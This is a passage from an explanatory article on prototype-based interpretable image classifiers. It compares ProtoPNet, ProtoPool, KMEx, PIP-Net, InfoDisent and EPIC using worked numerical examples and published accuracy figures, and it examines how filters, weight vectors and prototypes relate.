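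Δ = m · log( (1 + δ)(2 − δ) )

points, and no other class gains more than Δ. The number δ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how far the prototypes may move. If the correct class led by at least 2Δ before projection, the prediction stays the same.

The guarantee is weak in practice. The product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) always lies between 2 and 2.25, so with ten prototypes per class, as in the experiments, Δ is between 6.9 and 8.1. The guarantee therefore applies only if the correct class leads by at least about 14 points, however little the prototypes move. The woodpecker's head and wing together contributed about 11. The theorem also assumes weights of 0 where training uses −0.5 before the first projection. Its conditions can fail even when the prediction is safe. In the example, the brown-wing prototype moved by 0.1, but the theorem allows at most about 0.04. Under the theorem, small enough movements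 still cannot overturn a confident prediction, and the cluster loss helps keep the movements small. Measured accuracy is better evidence of how well the network classifies after projection.

The third stage refits the weights W while the convolutional layers and prototypes stay fixed, so each prototype remains identical to its training patch. Fixing them also makes the problem convex, so any minimum the search finds is a global minimum. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to pushes these weights from −0.5 towards 0. Chen and colleagues use this penalty to avoid explanations of the form "this is a cardinal because it doesn't look like a blue jay".

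### Accuracy on birds

The main benchmark is CUB-200-2011, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes per species, or 2,000 in total. They compared ProtoPNet with ordinary classifiers built from the same convolutional layers and trained on the same photographs, cropped to the bird:

| Convolutional layers | ProtoPNet | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
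| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet's prototypes improved accuracy with the two VGG networks and reduced it slightly with the four stronger networks, by at most 3.5 percentage points.

Adding the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy on cropped bird images to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong classifier without built-in explanations. The combined score is still a weighted sum of similarities, but its explanation draws on up to 6,000 prototypes. The comparison favours ProtoPNet because it sets three networks against one, and combining ordinary classifiers usually improves their accuracy too. On uncropped photographs, the three ProtoPNets reached 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7% individually and 80.8% combined.

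### Sharing prototypes between classes

Giving every class its own prototypes leads to repetition, because many bird species share features such as yellow feathers or black wings. The number of prototypes also grows with the number of classes. At ten prototypes per class, ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need 10,000.

*Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) introduced ProtoPool, in which all classes draw on a common pool of prototypes instead. Each class has up to ten slots, and training determines which prototype from the pool fills each one. A slot starts as a mixture of all the prototypes and settles on one during training. A penalty discourages a class from filling two slots with the same prototype. Two species of yellow warbler, for example, can share prototypes for yellow feathers and have separate ones for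 their heads. To project a prototype, ProtoPool searches the training images of all the classes that share it.

ProtoPool also summarises the similarity grid differently, by subtracting the mean similarity from the maximum, so a prototype that resembles the whole image scores low. The earlier channel for the bird's eye would score 9 − 1 = 8, and the one for the gravel 4 − 4 = 0. This should discourage background prototypes.

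With the layers of ResNet-34, ProtoPool reached 80.3% accuracy on CUB-200-2011 with 202 prototypes, while ProtoPNet reached 79.5% with 1,655. Sharing prototypes between classes therefore let ProtoPool use about an eighth as many without losing accuracy. TesNet, a variant that doesn't share prototypes, was more accurate than both, at 82.7% with 2,000 prototypes. When prototypes are shared, a match with one for yellow feathers adds points to several species, so the classifier needs other prototypes to distinguish between them.

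### Building prototypes in or explaining an existing network

The argument for building prototypes into a classifier is that its explanations then consist of quantities it uses to make predictions. Li and colleagues point out that post-hoc analysis can produce several convincing but conflicting explanations of one prediction, none of them correct. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2024) describes a case from climate research in which several post-hoc methods gave inconsistent explanations of the same convolutional network. ProtoPNet avoids such conflicts because it computes each class score as a weighted sum of prototype similarities, and those similarities and weights are the explanation.

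Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of filters. A researcher could find the patches that activate a filter most strongly and treat them as its prototype. But these patches play no part in the network's computation, so Chen and colleagues say explanations based on them are not always faithful to its decisions. This objection to the patches is fair, but the filter itself is part of the computation, and with an averaging head its contribution to each score is known exactly.

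Built-in prototypes are also only as informative as the patches that represent them. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*, Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) tested three prototype-based classifiers on mammograms. The classifiers were competitive with ordinary networks in their predictions, but their prototypes were not yet good enough. The researchers argue that a classifier with poor prototypes is no better than a black box.

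Even good prototypes explain only the network that contains them. Suppose a conservation group uses an ordinary VGG-16 to identify birds and wants to know why it confuses two species of sparrow. Training a ProtoPNet from the same VGG-16 filters won't answer the question, because the ProtoPNet is a different classifier, with altered filters, two added layers and a new classification head. If their accuracies were 76.1% and 74.6%, like those in the table, the two networks would classify at least 1.5% of the test photographs differently, and possibly many more. They might also classify a photograph the same way for different reasons.

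*This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype networks and related work, reports that separate training runs find different prototypes, so explanations don't carry over reliably from one run to the next. It also reports that training can take longer and be less stable than for ordinary networks, and that part-prototype networks are not yet in wide use. Rymarczyk and colleagues, who favour built-in explanations, acknowledge that post-hoc methods are easier to implement because they don't change the architecture.

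Someone choosing a new classifier may reasonably accept a small loss of accuracy to get scores that split into visible comparisons. But explaining a classifier already in use means working with the filters it has.

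## How a filter differs from a prototype

A 1 × 1 filter and a ProtoPNet prototype are both lists of D numbers, one per channel, and the network compares both with every position of a feature map. Only the comparison differs. Let z be the activations at one position and p the list of numbers. The filter computes the dot product z·p, usually followed by a constant and a ReLU, while the prototype layer computes the squared distance between z and p. Multiplying out the squares connects the two:

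‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2z·p + ‖p‖²

Here ‖z‖² is the sum of the squared entries of z, and its square root, ‖z‖, is the norm (or length) of z. The first term depends only on the image, the middle term is the filter's output times −2, and the last term depends only on the prototype.

A network can therefore run a prototype layer as a convolution, which is why Chen and colleagues describe theirs as a generalized convolution. In *Similarity or distance?*, a thread on the PyTorch forum, a user quotes the official ProtoPNet code and asks how it can compute a distance. The code squares every activation and slides a filter of ones over the result, which gives ‖z‖² at each position. It then slides the prototypes over the original activations to get z·p, and combines both terms with ‖p‖² to get the squared distance. A final ReLU presumably removes tiny negative values caused by rounding, since an exact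 squared distance is never negative.

### When the two comparisons agree

The prototype p nearest to an image part z is the one with the largest 2z·p − ‖p‖², because the ‖z‖² term in the squared distance is the same for every prototype. This quantity is the output of a filter with weights 2p and constant term −‖p‖². *Interpreting What Typical Fault Signals Look Like via Prototype-matching* (2024), a paper on machine faults, states on this basis that a layer of squared-distance prototypes is equivalent to a linear model. This is right for choosing among prototypes, but ProtoPNet then takes logarithms and maxima, so its class scores are not linear in the activations.

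Subtracting the constant ‖p‖² can change which prototype matches best. The female cardinal's brown wing in the earlier example had activations (0.5, 0.4). Its dot products are 0.49 with the red-wing prototype (0.9, 0.1), 0.45 with the brown-wing prototype (0.5, 0.5) and 0.41 with the blue-wing prototype (0.1, 0.9). By dot product alone, the red-wing prototype would match best. Doubling each dot product and subtracting that prototype's ‖p‖² gives 0.16, 0.40 and 0, which puts the brown-wing prototype first again.

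Now suppose we have one prototype and want to rank many image parts, as researchers do when they look for top-activating images. This time ‖p‖² stays the same and ‖z‖² varies. If all the parts have equal norm, the squared distance falls steadily as z·p rises, and the filter and the prototype rank the parts identically. If the norms differ, the rankings can conflict. With p = (1, 0):

| Part z | Filter output, z·p | Squared distance | Cosine similarity |
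|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.64 | 1 |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 13 | 0.71 |

The filter ranks (3, 3) above (1, 0), while the prototype ranks (1, 0) first and (3, 3) last. The second entry of p is 0. In a filter, this means that the second channel doesn't affect the output, so (3, 0) and (3, 3) get the same output, whereas in a prototype it means that the best match has no activity in that channel.

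Cosine similarity divides the dot product by both norms, so it depends only on the angle between z and p, and ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Unlike the filter's output, it doesn't increase with the norm of z, so the faint part (0.2, 0) is a perfect match, which it is not under the distance. According to *This Looks Like Those* (2023), TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet use cosine similarity because prototypes of length 1 can improve accuracy. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (2021) rescales both vectors to a fixed length, so the convolution outputs exactly the cosine similarity. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so all three comparisons give the same ranking.

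The two terms don't always follow these distinctions. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) describes a "dot-product prototype" that is effectively a filter because it skips the rescaling to length 1.

### Extreme images and typical images

A filter's output keeps growing as the input moves further in the filter's direction, whereas a distance-based prototype's similarity is highest when the input equals the prototype. The edge filter [−1, 1; −1, 1] gives 10 on the patch [0, 5; 0, 5] and 20 on [0, 10; 0, 10], because doubling the contrast doubles the output. Activation maximization therefore needs a penalty or a limit on pixel values even for a linear filter, whose output otherwise has no maximum. If [0, 5; 0, 5] were a prototype instead, the second patch would be a worse match than the first, at a squared distance of 50 rather than 0.

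Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2023) draw the same contrast in *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training*. When many inputs have the same nearest prototype, they concentrate around a point close to it, whereas many inputs that have their largest dot product with the same vector accumulate along its direction and may lie at any distance along it.

A filter's top-activating images are extreme rather than typical. Suppose a wing filter's mean activation is 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5 on five ordinary photographs of cardinals and 12 on a sixth, a close-up in which the wing fills the frame. The close-up is the top-activating image, but a prototype placed at the average activation, 5, would be nearest to the fifth photograph.

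An extreme image accurately shows a filter's pattern at its strongest, and with an averaging head it receives the largest contribution from that filter. But it is a poor guide to what the filter responds to in an ordinary photograph. Showing images near the filter's average activation doesn't fix this, because different images can produce the same activation. An activation of 5 could come from a small wing, a blurred wing or a partial match with something else. A prototype needs several channels at once to mark a meaningful point in activation space.

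Distances can also be used to detect inputs that resemble nothing in the training data. *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* (2018) mentions outlier detection as an advantage of prototype methods. A model can reject an input that is far from every prototype, whereas a filter's dot product may be very large for an input far outside the usual range.

### An ordinary classifier as a prototype model

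Despite these differences, an ordinary convolutional classifier can count as a prototype model. *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs* (Boubekki and Clemmensen, 2026) defines a self-explainable model as one that measures the similarity between features and prototypes, then turns the similarities into class scores by a simple operation. The paper proves that a convolutional classifier fits this definition, with the weight vectors of its classification head as the prototypes, one per class.

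The proof exchanges two operations. Let z₁, …, z_R be the activations at the R = H × W positions of the last feature map, and let aₙ be the row of the head's matrix A that belongs to class n. The score of class n is

((z₁ + … + z_R) / R) · aₙ = (z₁·aₙ + … + z_R·aₙ) / R

The left side is the usual computation, where the network averages the positions and then multiplies by the weights. On the right, the network compares every position with aₙ and then averages the results. If the dot product is the measure of similarity and the average is the simple operation, the right side fits the definition of a self-explainable model.

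The four parts of the female cardinal have activations (0.5, 0.4) for the wing, (0.3, 0.6) for the head, (0.2, 0.2) for the branch and (0, 0) for the sky. Their average is (0.25, 0.3), so if the weights for "cardinal" are (2, −1), the score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. Applying the weights to each part separately gives 0.6, 0, 0.2 and 0, which also average 0.2.

The theorem requires average pooling directly followed by a single linear layer, as in ResNet and DenseNet, so it doesn't cover networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16. Even where it applies, the resulting model differs from ProtoPNet, which keeps only the best match for each prototype. The averaging head sums over all positions, including those on the branch, which supply a quarter of the cardinal's score.

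### Are the weight vectors near the data?

Boubekki and Clemmensen don't consider the weight vectors satisfactory prototypes. Each class has only one, so the class "cardinal" can't have separate prototypes for males and females. In preliminary experiments, they gave the head several weight vectors per class and merged their outputs, but one direction came to dominate each class.

The weight vectors are also poorly aligned with the data. In a ResNet-34 trained on the bird photographs of CUB-200, the average cosine similarity between a weight vector and the images was only 0.51 for its own class and 0.00 for other classes. The figures were similar for handwritten digits and for STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Boubekki and Clemmensen explain that training rewards separating the classes. A weight vector defines the half of the space in which its class mostly lies, but the class need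 not lie along the vector.

Suppose cardinals have pooled activations of about (5, 4) and blue jays about (4, 5). The weights (1, −1) for "cardinal" and (−1, 1) for "blue jay" separate them perfectly. Yet the cosine between the cardinal weights (1, −1) and the typical cardinal activations (5, 4) is only 0.11, because the weights cancel out the activity that both species share, which doesn't help tell them apart.

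ReLU limits the cosine further because it removes negative activations, while the weights can still be negative. If negative entries make up half of a weight vector's squared norm, its cosine with any activation vector is at most √0.5, or about 0.71.

Méndez, Confalonieri and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion in *Supervised Classification Heads as Semantic Prototypes*. They replaced the usual class scores in five vision models with the cosine between the image's features and each class's weight vector. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by at most about one percentage point. For ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, it fell from 83.3% to 82.7%. They also found, in a model that isn't convolutional, that similarities between the weight vectors matched similarities between the class names (as measured by a text model) better than averages of up to 50 images per class did.

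The two results are compatible because classification by cosine only requires an image to be closer to its own class's vector than to any other, and 0.51 is well above 0.00. Méndez and colleagues show that the weight vectors identify classes, which is a weaker property than resembling typical members.

They also cite a theory called neural collapse, which predicts that weight vectors and class means become parallel at the end of training. They caution that it assumes balanced classes, no more classes than channels, and training that continues after the errors reach zero. The theory subtracts the average of all classes from each class mean. In the example, that average is (4.5, 4.5), so the cardinals' mean becomes (0.5, −0.5), which is parallel to (1, −1). So a low cosine between a weight vector and the raw activations doesn't contradict the theory.

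### Replacing the head with cluster centres

If the weight vectors lie far from the data, one solution is to compute prototypes that lie close to it. Gautam and colleagues introduced a method for this called KMEx, or K-Means Explainer. It leaves the convolutional layers unchanged and works as follows:

1. Compute the pooled vector v of every training image.
2. Within each class, group these vectors with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and moves each centre to the mean of its group.
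3. Discard the classification head, and give a new image the class of the nearest centre.

KMEx displays each centre as the training image closest to it. With two centres for "cardinal", it could show a male and a female. These prototypes represent whole images because pooling has already merged the parts.

On seven datasets, KMEx's accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of that of the ResNet-34 it started from. On CUB-200, it reached 78.4%, compared with 78.6% for the original. This is less surprising given that *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) reports that classifying by class means gives results close to those of trained linear heads. The older method in *Robust Classification with Convolutional Prototype Learning* (2018) also assigns images to the nearest prototype, but trains the prototypes and the network together.

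With one centre p per class, the algebra above shows that KMEx is equivalent to a linear head with weights 2p and a constant of −‖p‖². For the cardinals and blue jays, the centres (5, 4) and (4, 5) give the same decisions as the weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1). KMEx therefore improves the position of the vectors, but the classifier is still linear. It needs several centres per class to draw boundaries that a single linear layer cannot.

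Boubekki and Clemmensen compared the three kinds of prototype on CUB-200, here with five KMEx centres per class:

| Prototypes | Cosine with own class | Cosine with other classes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight vectors of the head | 0.51 | 0.00 | 79.1% |
| KMEx centres | 0.87 | 0.45 | 78.6% |
| ProtoPNet prototypes | 0.98 | 0.97 | 66.4% |

With one centre per class, the KMEx cosines were 0.93 for a centre's own class and 0.47 for other classes. The high value is expected because centres are means of the data. The lower value indicates how much activity all birds share.

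ProtoPNet must rely on something the cosine doesn't measure. In the table, its prototypes are almost as well aligned with other species as with their own, which seems too small a difference to separate 200 species. But on handwritten digits, where both cosines were 1.00 to two decimal places, ProtoPNet still classified 99.4% of test images correctly.

Boubekki and Clemmensen attribute the high values to the different geometry that ProtoPNet's training produces. The sigmoid in ProtoPNet's last convolutional layer may contribute by keeping all activations between 0 and 1. Positive activations don't guarantee a high cosine unless they also differ only slightly from a shared level. Consider a prototype at (0.6, 0.5) and two image parts, one identical to it and one at (0.5, 0.6). Their cosines with the prototype are 1 and 0.98, but ProtoPNet's logarithm turns their squared distances of 0 and 0.02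 into similarities of 9.21 and 3.93.

Another explanation is that many of the prototypes are redundant. In a version of ProtoPNet adapted to whole images, Gautam and colleagues found that 61% of the prototypes for handwritten digits were not the nearest prototype to any training image. We can't determine from the average cosines how much each explanation contributes.

ProtoPNet's 66.4% accuracy in this comparison may be due more to the training and the images than to its use of prototypes, because Chen and colleagues reported 79.2% with the same convolutional layers on photographs cropped to the bird.

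### Prototypes from earlier layers

Pooling discards the location of each pattern, so Boubekki and Clemmensen also apply k-means before pooling. Their first version, B4, clusters the activations at individual positions of the last feature map, the output of the fourth block of ResNet-34. For a new image, it assigns each position to the nearest centre and predicts the class whose centres occur most often. If 20 of 49 positions are nearest to "cardinal" centres and no other class has more than 10, B4 predicts "cardinal".

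The second version, B234, combines the outputs of the last three blocks. These have different resolutions, so the method enlarges them to a common size, rescales them so that no block dominates, and joins the activations at each position into one vector. Colouring each position by its nearest centre divides the photograph into regions, in finer detail than the last layer provides. A second map shows how strongly each region supports a class according to the original head.

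On CUB-200, B4 reached 75.2% accuracy and B234 only 52.8%, compared with 79.1% for the original network. Using earlier layers lowered accuracy from 99.4% to 98.5% on handwritten digits but by 26 points on birds, so the abstract's description of the loss as "slight" is fair for the digits but not for the birds. Earlier layers contain more information about texture and colour and less about species, so their clusters produce detailed maps but classify poorly. A region on a B234 map can match a real pattern in the network's activations and still be of little use for telling one sparrow from another.

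### Does the theorem explain the network?

The theorem's main strength is that the similarities add up to exactly the class score. It therefore avoids an objection that Djoumessi and Berens (2026) raise in *SoftCAM*, a paper on medical images, that most explanation methods only approximate a trained network's decisions. But class activation mapping already splits the score by position in the same way, so the theorem describes that heatmap in a new way without adding a new measurement.

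The proof also holds for any weights, so a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about birds, is a self-explainable model. The definition specifies the form of the computation but doesn't require that a person could understand the prototypes.

The network's predictions don't determine the prototypes. Adding the same vector to every row of the weight matrix A changes all class scores by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities stay the same. For example, adding (4.5, 4.5) changes the cardinal's weights from (1, −1) to (5.5, 3.5) and the blue jay's from (−1, 1) to (3.5, 5.5). This raises the cosine between the "cardinal" vector and a typical cardinal from 0.11 to 0.99. Whether the network's prototypes resemble its data therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice among equivalent sets of weights. Comparisons between classes avoid this problem because the difference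 between two rows doesn't change.

KMEx provides prototypes that people can look at, but it replaces the original classifier with a different one. Gautam and colleagues describe the result as "another model" rather than a post-hoc explanation. As with ProtoPNet, the new model may make different predictions from the original even if their accuracy is similar. But KMEx keeps all of the original's convolutional layers, so it is a much closer stand-in than a newly trained ProtoPNet would be.

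Boubekki and Clemmensen conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently black boxes and that reinterpreting their operations can make them less opaque. This is reasonable for the last step of the computation, but the theorem does not cover how the earlier layers produce the activations that the head compares. In ResNet-34, each weight vector contains 512 numbers, one for each filter in the last layer, so anyone who wants to know what the "cardinal" prototype looks like still has to find out what those filters respond to.

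## Using channels as prototypes

The head of an ordinary classifier computes each class score as a sum of contributions, one per channel. If every channel responded to a single recognisable pattern, a list of those patterns with their contributions would explain the score. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such channels, because many filters are polysemantic. Some researchers therefore change the training so that each channel responds to one pattern. Others keep the trained network and look for better coordinates for its last feature map.

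### Training each filter on one part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, wanted each filter in the last layers to learn, without part labels, to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head. Their method compares a filter's n × n channel with n² templates, one for each position. Each template's value is τ at its own position, falls to 0 a quarter of the channel's width away, and is −τ at half the width and beyond. Another template, with the value −τ everywhere, represents images without the part.

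An extra loss for each filter encourages high mutual information between its channels and the templates, so that each channel clearly fits one template. The loss is low if every image from the filter's own category produces one compact peak and all other images leave the filter inactive. The filter's own category is the one whose images activate it most on average. The network also multiplies each channel by the template centred on its peak and sets negative results to zero, which removes activity far from the peak.

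To test the filters, Zhang and colleagues measured how often a filter's most active region overlapped the same annotated part, with an IoU above 0.2. In a VGG-16 trained to distinguish six kinds of animal, the average frequency rose from 0.72 to 0.90, and accuracy rose from 89.7% to 91.6%. In networks trained to recognise only one kind of animal, this average also rose, but accuracy fell by up to 3.3 percentage points. The comparison somewhat favours the new filters because it uses their channels after the multiplication, which makes the activity compact whatever the filter has learned.

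The templates are designed for parts that appear once in an image and belong to one category. Two species of yellow warbler could not share a filter for yellow feathers, for example. Zhang and colleagues left shared parts and textures to future work. They also didn't test residual networks such as ResNet, where skip connections add the outputs of earlier layers to those of later ones, so one channel usually carries the patterns of several filters.

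### PIP-Net

PIP-Net drops both the templates and the limit of one category per filter. Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) designed it to fix a weakness in ProtoPNet's training, which pulls images of the same class towards the same prototypes. Their toy example is a set of drawings in which two children are happy if there is a sun or a dog, and sad otherwise. People would expect separate prototypes for the sun and the dog, but because both occur in the class "happy", a single vector that matches both could satisfy ProtoPNet's losses.

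PIP-Net has no separate prototype vectors. Each channel of the last feature map is a prototype, and the network computes a class score as follows:

1. Run the image through the convolutional layers to get D channels.
2. At each position, apply softmax across the D channels, so that their values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.
3. For each channel, keep the maximum over all positions. This is the presence pₖ of prototype k.
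4. Multiply each presence by the class's weight for that prototype and add up the products. No weight can be negative, and training pushes most of them to zero.

PIP-Net applies a softmax across the channels at each position, so a channel's value depends on the outputs of all the filters in the layer. Suppose three filters output 4, 1 and 0 at some position. Softmax turns these into 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, which assigns the position almost entirely to the first prototype. If the outputs were 4, 4 and 0, the first prototype would get only 0.50, although its filter's output is the same.

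Nauta and colleagues give the example of presence values (0.9, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.8, 1.0), where the first, fifth and sixth prototypes are clearly present. Suppose the weights for "cardinal" are 2 for the first prototype, 1.5 for the fifth and 0 for the rest. The cardinal score is 2 × 0.9 + 1.5 × 0.8 = 3.0. If "blue jay" has weights of 3 for the second prototype, 1 for the fourth and 0.5 for the sixth, its score is 3 × 0 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6. The second prototype might be a blue wing. Its absence adds 0 to the blue jay score rather than lowering it, so these products fully explain both scores.

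Nauta and colleagues compare this to filling in a scoring sheet. They apply softmax to the class scores only during training, because it would give three classes with scores of 0 a probability of one third each. PIP-Net outputs the zeros instead, so it can abstain when it detects no prototype that counts toward a class. This works only if unfamiliar patches don't match a prototype with a positive weight. Because the prototype values at each position add up to 1, an unfamiliar patch's values must either be spread thinly over many prototypes or fall on ones that no class uses for PIP-Net to abstain.

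### How PIP-Net learns its prototypes

Training begins without class labels. The algorithm makes two views of every image, using random alterations mild enough that a person would still consider the views similar. If z′[h, w] and z″[h, w] are the lists of softmax values at the same patch in the two views, the alignment loss is

L_A = −(1/HW) · Σ log( z′[h, w] · z″[h, w] )

where the sum runs over all positions. With two prototypes, a patch that gets (1, 0) in both views has a dot product of 1 and adds nothing to the loss. A patch that gets (0.5, 0.5) in both views has a dot product of 0.5 and adds 0.69, even though the views agree perfectly. The loss therefore rewards assigning each patch to a single prototype as well as assigning both views to the same one.

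A network could bring L_A to zero by assigning every patch of every image to one prototype. To prevent this, a second loss checks that each prototype occurs somewhere in the current batch of images:

L_T = −(1/D) · Σ log( tanh( sₖ ) + ε )

Here sₖ is the presence of prototype k summed over the batch, and ε is a small constant. Tanh rises steeply from 0 and levels off at 1. Before averaging, the penalty is 3.0 for a prototype with a total presence of 0.05, 0.27 for a total of 1, and almost zero for a total of 10. Common patterns such as sky can therefore occur much more often than rare ones without being penalized for it.

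After this first phase, the algorithm adds the classification error and trains the whole network. The number of channels is an upper limit on the number of prototypes, since a prototype with a weight of zero for every class does not affect the scores. Nauta and colleagues report that more than 99% of the weights can be zero.

### When users find the prototypes unclear

L_A compares two views of the same patch, and L_T only counts how often a prototype occurs, so neither loss compares different patches. A prototype could therefore respond to both throats and heads, as long as it does so consistently in both views.

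Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, report that users often meet such mixed prototypes in PIP-Net. Their method, YoursProtoP, lets a user split one by labelling some of the patches that activate the prototype most strongly as concept A or concept B. The method then copies the prototype's filter, along with its class weights, and trains only the original and the copy. It trains one to respond to the A patches, the other to respond to the B patches, and both to stay inactive elsewhere, using patches from other prototypes. Finally, it resets the class weights of the two new prototypes and trains them for one pass through the data.

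Hundreds of prototypes are too many to check by hand, so an algorithm looks for likely candidates. It links patches of a prototype that have similar activations, then searches for separate groups in which all the patches are similar to each other. It ranks the prototypes, starting with those whose groups differ most.

Michalski and colleagues had 18 people examine the ten highest-ranked prototypes for each of three datasets:

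| Dataset | Prototypes judged inconsistent | Split prototypes judged more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB-200-2011) | 91.7% | 88.3% |
| Cars | 86.1% | 84.2% |
| Cats and dogs | 70.6% | 80.4% |

These figures show that the algorithm can find prototypes that people consider mixed, but not how many PIP-Net prototypes are unclear overall, because the algorithm had picked out the worst ones. The improvement after splitting is less certain, since the participants had just labelled the two concepts themselves and may have expected a better result. Agreement between users about which patch belonged to which concept was 89% for birds but only 50% for cats and dogs. Michalski and colleagues suspect that some of the cat and dog prototypes contained more than two concepts, which the method could only separate in several rounds.

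For birds, they also measured the share of a prototype's strongest patches that contain its most common annotated part. Splitting raised this share from 0.84 to 0.90 for the ten poor prototypes they chose, and the network's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. The paper's table lists the 0.90 beside averages for whole networks, such as 0.44 for ProtoPNet, but these figures are not directly comparable. A better reference is the 0.92 quoted in the paper for PIP-Net with the same convolutional layers. More splits may reduce accuracy, which fell as the number of splits grew in tests on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds.

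### InfoDisent's new head

PIP-Net and YoursProtoP both change the filters. Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor (2024), in *InfoDisent*, keep a trained network's convolutional layers fixed and replace only its head. The new head first multiplies the activations at every position by an orthogonal matrix U, which rotates (and possibly reflects) the feature space but leaves all distances and angles unchanged. It then reduces each rotated channel K to one number:

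max(ReLU(K)) − max(ReLU(−K))

The network reduces each channel to one number, its highest positive value minus the size of its most negative one. A channel with the values 5, 1, 0 and −2 gives 5 − 2 = 3, whereas its mean would be 1. Only two positions affect the result, so each channel has to carry its information in one or two small patches, which can serve as prototypes. The last step multiplies these numbers by class weights that cannot be negative. Struski and colleagues train U and the class weights on the whole labelled dataset.

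Evidence can cancel within a channel. If a channel reaches 5 on a bird's beak and −5 on a branch, the pooled value is 0, the same as for an inactive channel.

On photographs of birds, the new head works about as well as the old one. With ResNet-34 on cropped images from CUB-200-2011, it reached 83.5%, compared with 82.4% for the original. The cost appears on ImageNet, where Borycki and colleagues give these accuracies:

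| Network | Original | InfoDisent |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.8% | 67.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 84.4% | 82.8% |
| Swin-S (a transformer) | 83.7% | 81.4% |

Struski and colleagues claim that InfoDisent matches classical models on ImageNet. The claim is fair for the transformer MaxViT, whose accuracy fell only from 83.4% to 83.3%, but not for ResNet-50, which lost 13 points. Struski and Tabor also worked on the paper with the less favourable figures, so a rival group's poor implementation can't explain them. ResNet-50 may have lost accuracy because its filters learned to work with a head that averages all positions, while the new head ignores most of them.

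Like KMEx, InfoDisent is therefore a new classifier built on old filters, and its prototypes don't explain the original's predictions.

### EPIC

EPIC (Borycki et al., 2025) keeps the rotation but also keeps the averaging and the original predictions. To find the prototypes of channel k, it sums the channel over all positions and takes the five training images with the largest sums. Ranking images by the sum gives the same order as ranking them by the mean, which is the value the head uses. EPIC also defines the images with the lowest sums as negative prototypes.

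Borycki and colleagues attribute the unrelated images they found in ordinary networks to patterns that are spread over several channels. They measure the problem with a quantity called purity. For a given image, find the position where channel k is highest, and let p be the list of all D activations at that position. The purity is

pₖ / ‖p‖

If only channel k is active there, the purity is 1. If all 512 channels of a ResNet-34 are equally active, it is 1/√512, or about 0.04. For two channels with p = (3, 4), channel 1 has a purity of 0.6 and channel 2 a purity of 0.8. (This is unrelated to the share of patches with a common part, which the literature on PIP-Net also calls purity.)

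To raise the purity, EPIC multiplies the activations at every position by an invertible matrix U with D rows and D columns. It then replaces the head's matrix A with AU⁻¹, which undoes the change. With

U = [0.6, 0.8; −0.8, 0.6]

the activations (3, 4) become (0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4, −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4) = (5, 0). Only the first new channel is active now, and its purity is 1. Suppose the weights of some class are A = (1, 2). The original score is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. The new weights are AU⁻¹ = (2.2, 0.4), and the new score is 2.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 = 11.

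The scores stay the same for every image because averaging and matrix multiplication can trade places, which is also the step behind Boubekki and Clemmensen's theorem. Let v be the average of the activations Z[h, w] over all positions. Then:

1. The average of U·Z[h, w] over all positions is U times the average of Z[h, w], which is Uv.
2. The new head computes (AU⁻¹)(Uv) = A(U⁻¹U)v = Av.

Av is the original list of class scores, so the probabilities and the predicted class are unchanged too. We can check this by adding a second position with activations (1, 0) to the example. The average is then (2, 2), and the score is 1 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 6. After U, the second position becomes (0.6, −0.8), the average becomes (2.8, −0.4), and the score is still 2.2 × 2.8 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.

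No choice of U can affect the predictions, so U can be trained for purity alone. The algorithm keeps all the network's weights fixed and adjusts U to raise the purity of each channel's top images. It needs the training images but not their class labels. Changing U also changes which images rank highest, so the algorithm searches for them again every two epochs (passes through the prototype images). It starts with 100 images per channel and gradually reduces the number to five. Training stops after 20 epochs, which take up to 16 hours on one graphics card for the larger networks on ImageNet.

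For all five networks in the table above, EPIC's accuracy equals the original network's to the last printed digit. One entry in another of the paper's tables contradicts the proof. For DenseNet-121 on photographs of dogs, the listed accuracy is 84.1% for the original and 75.4% for EPIC. Rounding errors could not cause such a drop. ProtoPNet's figure in the same comparison is also 75.4%, so the EPIC entry is probably a copying mistake.

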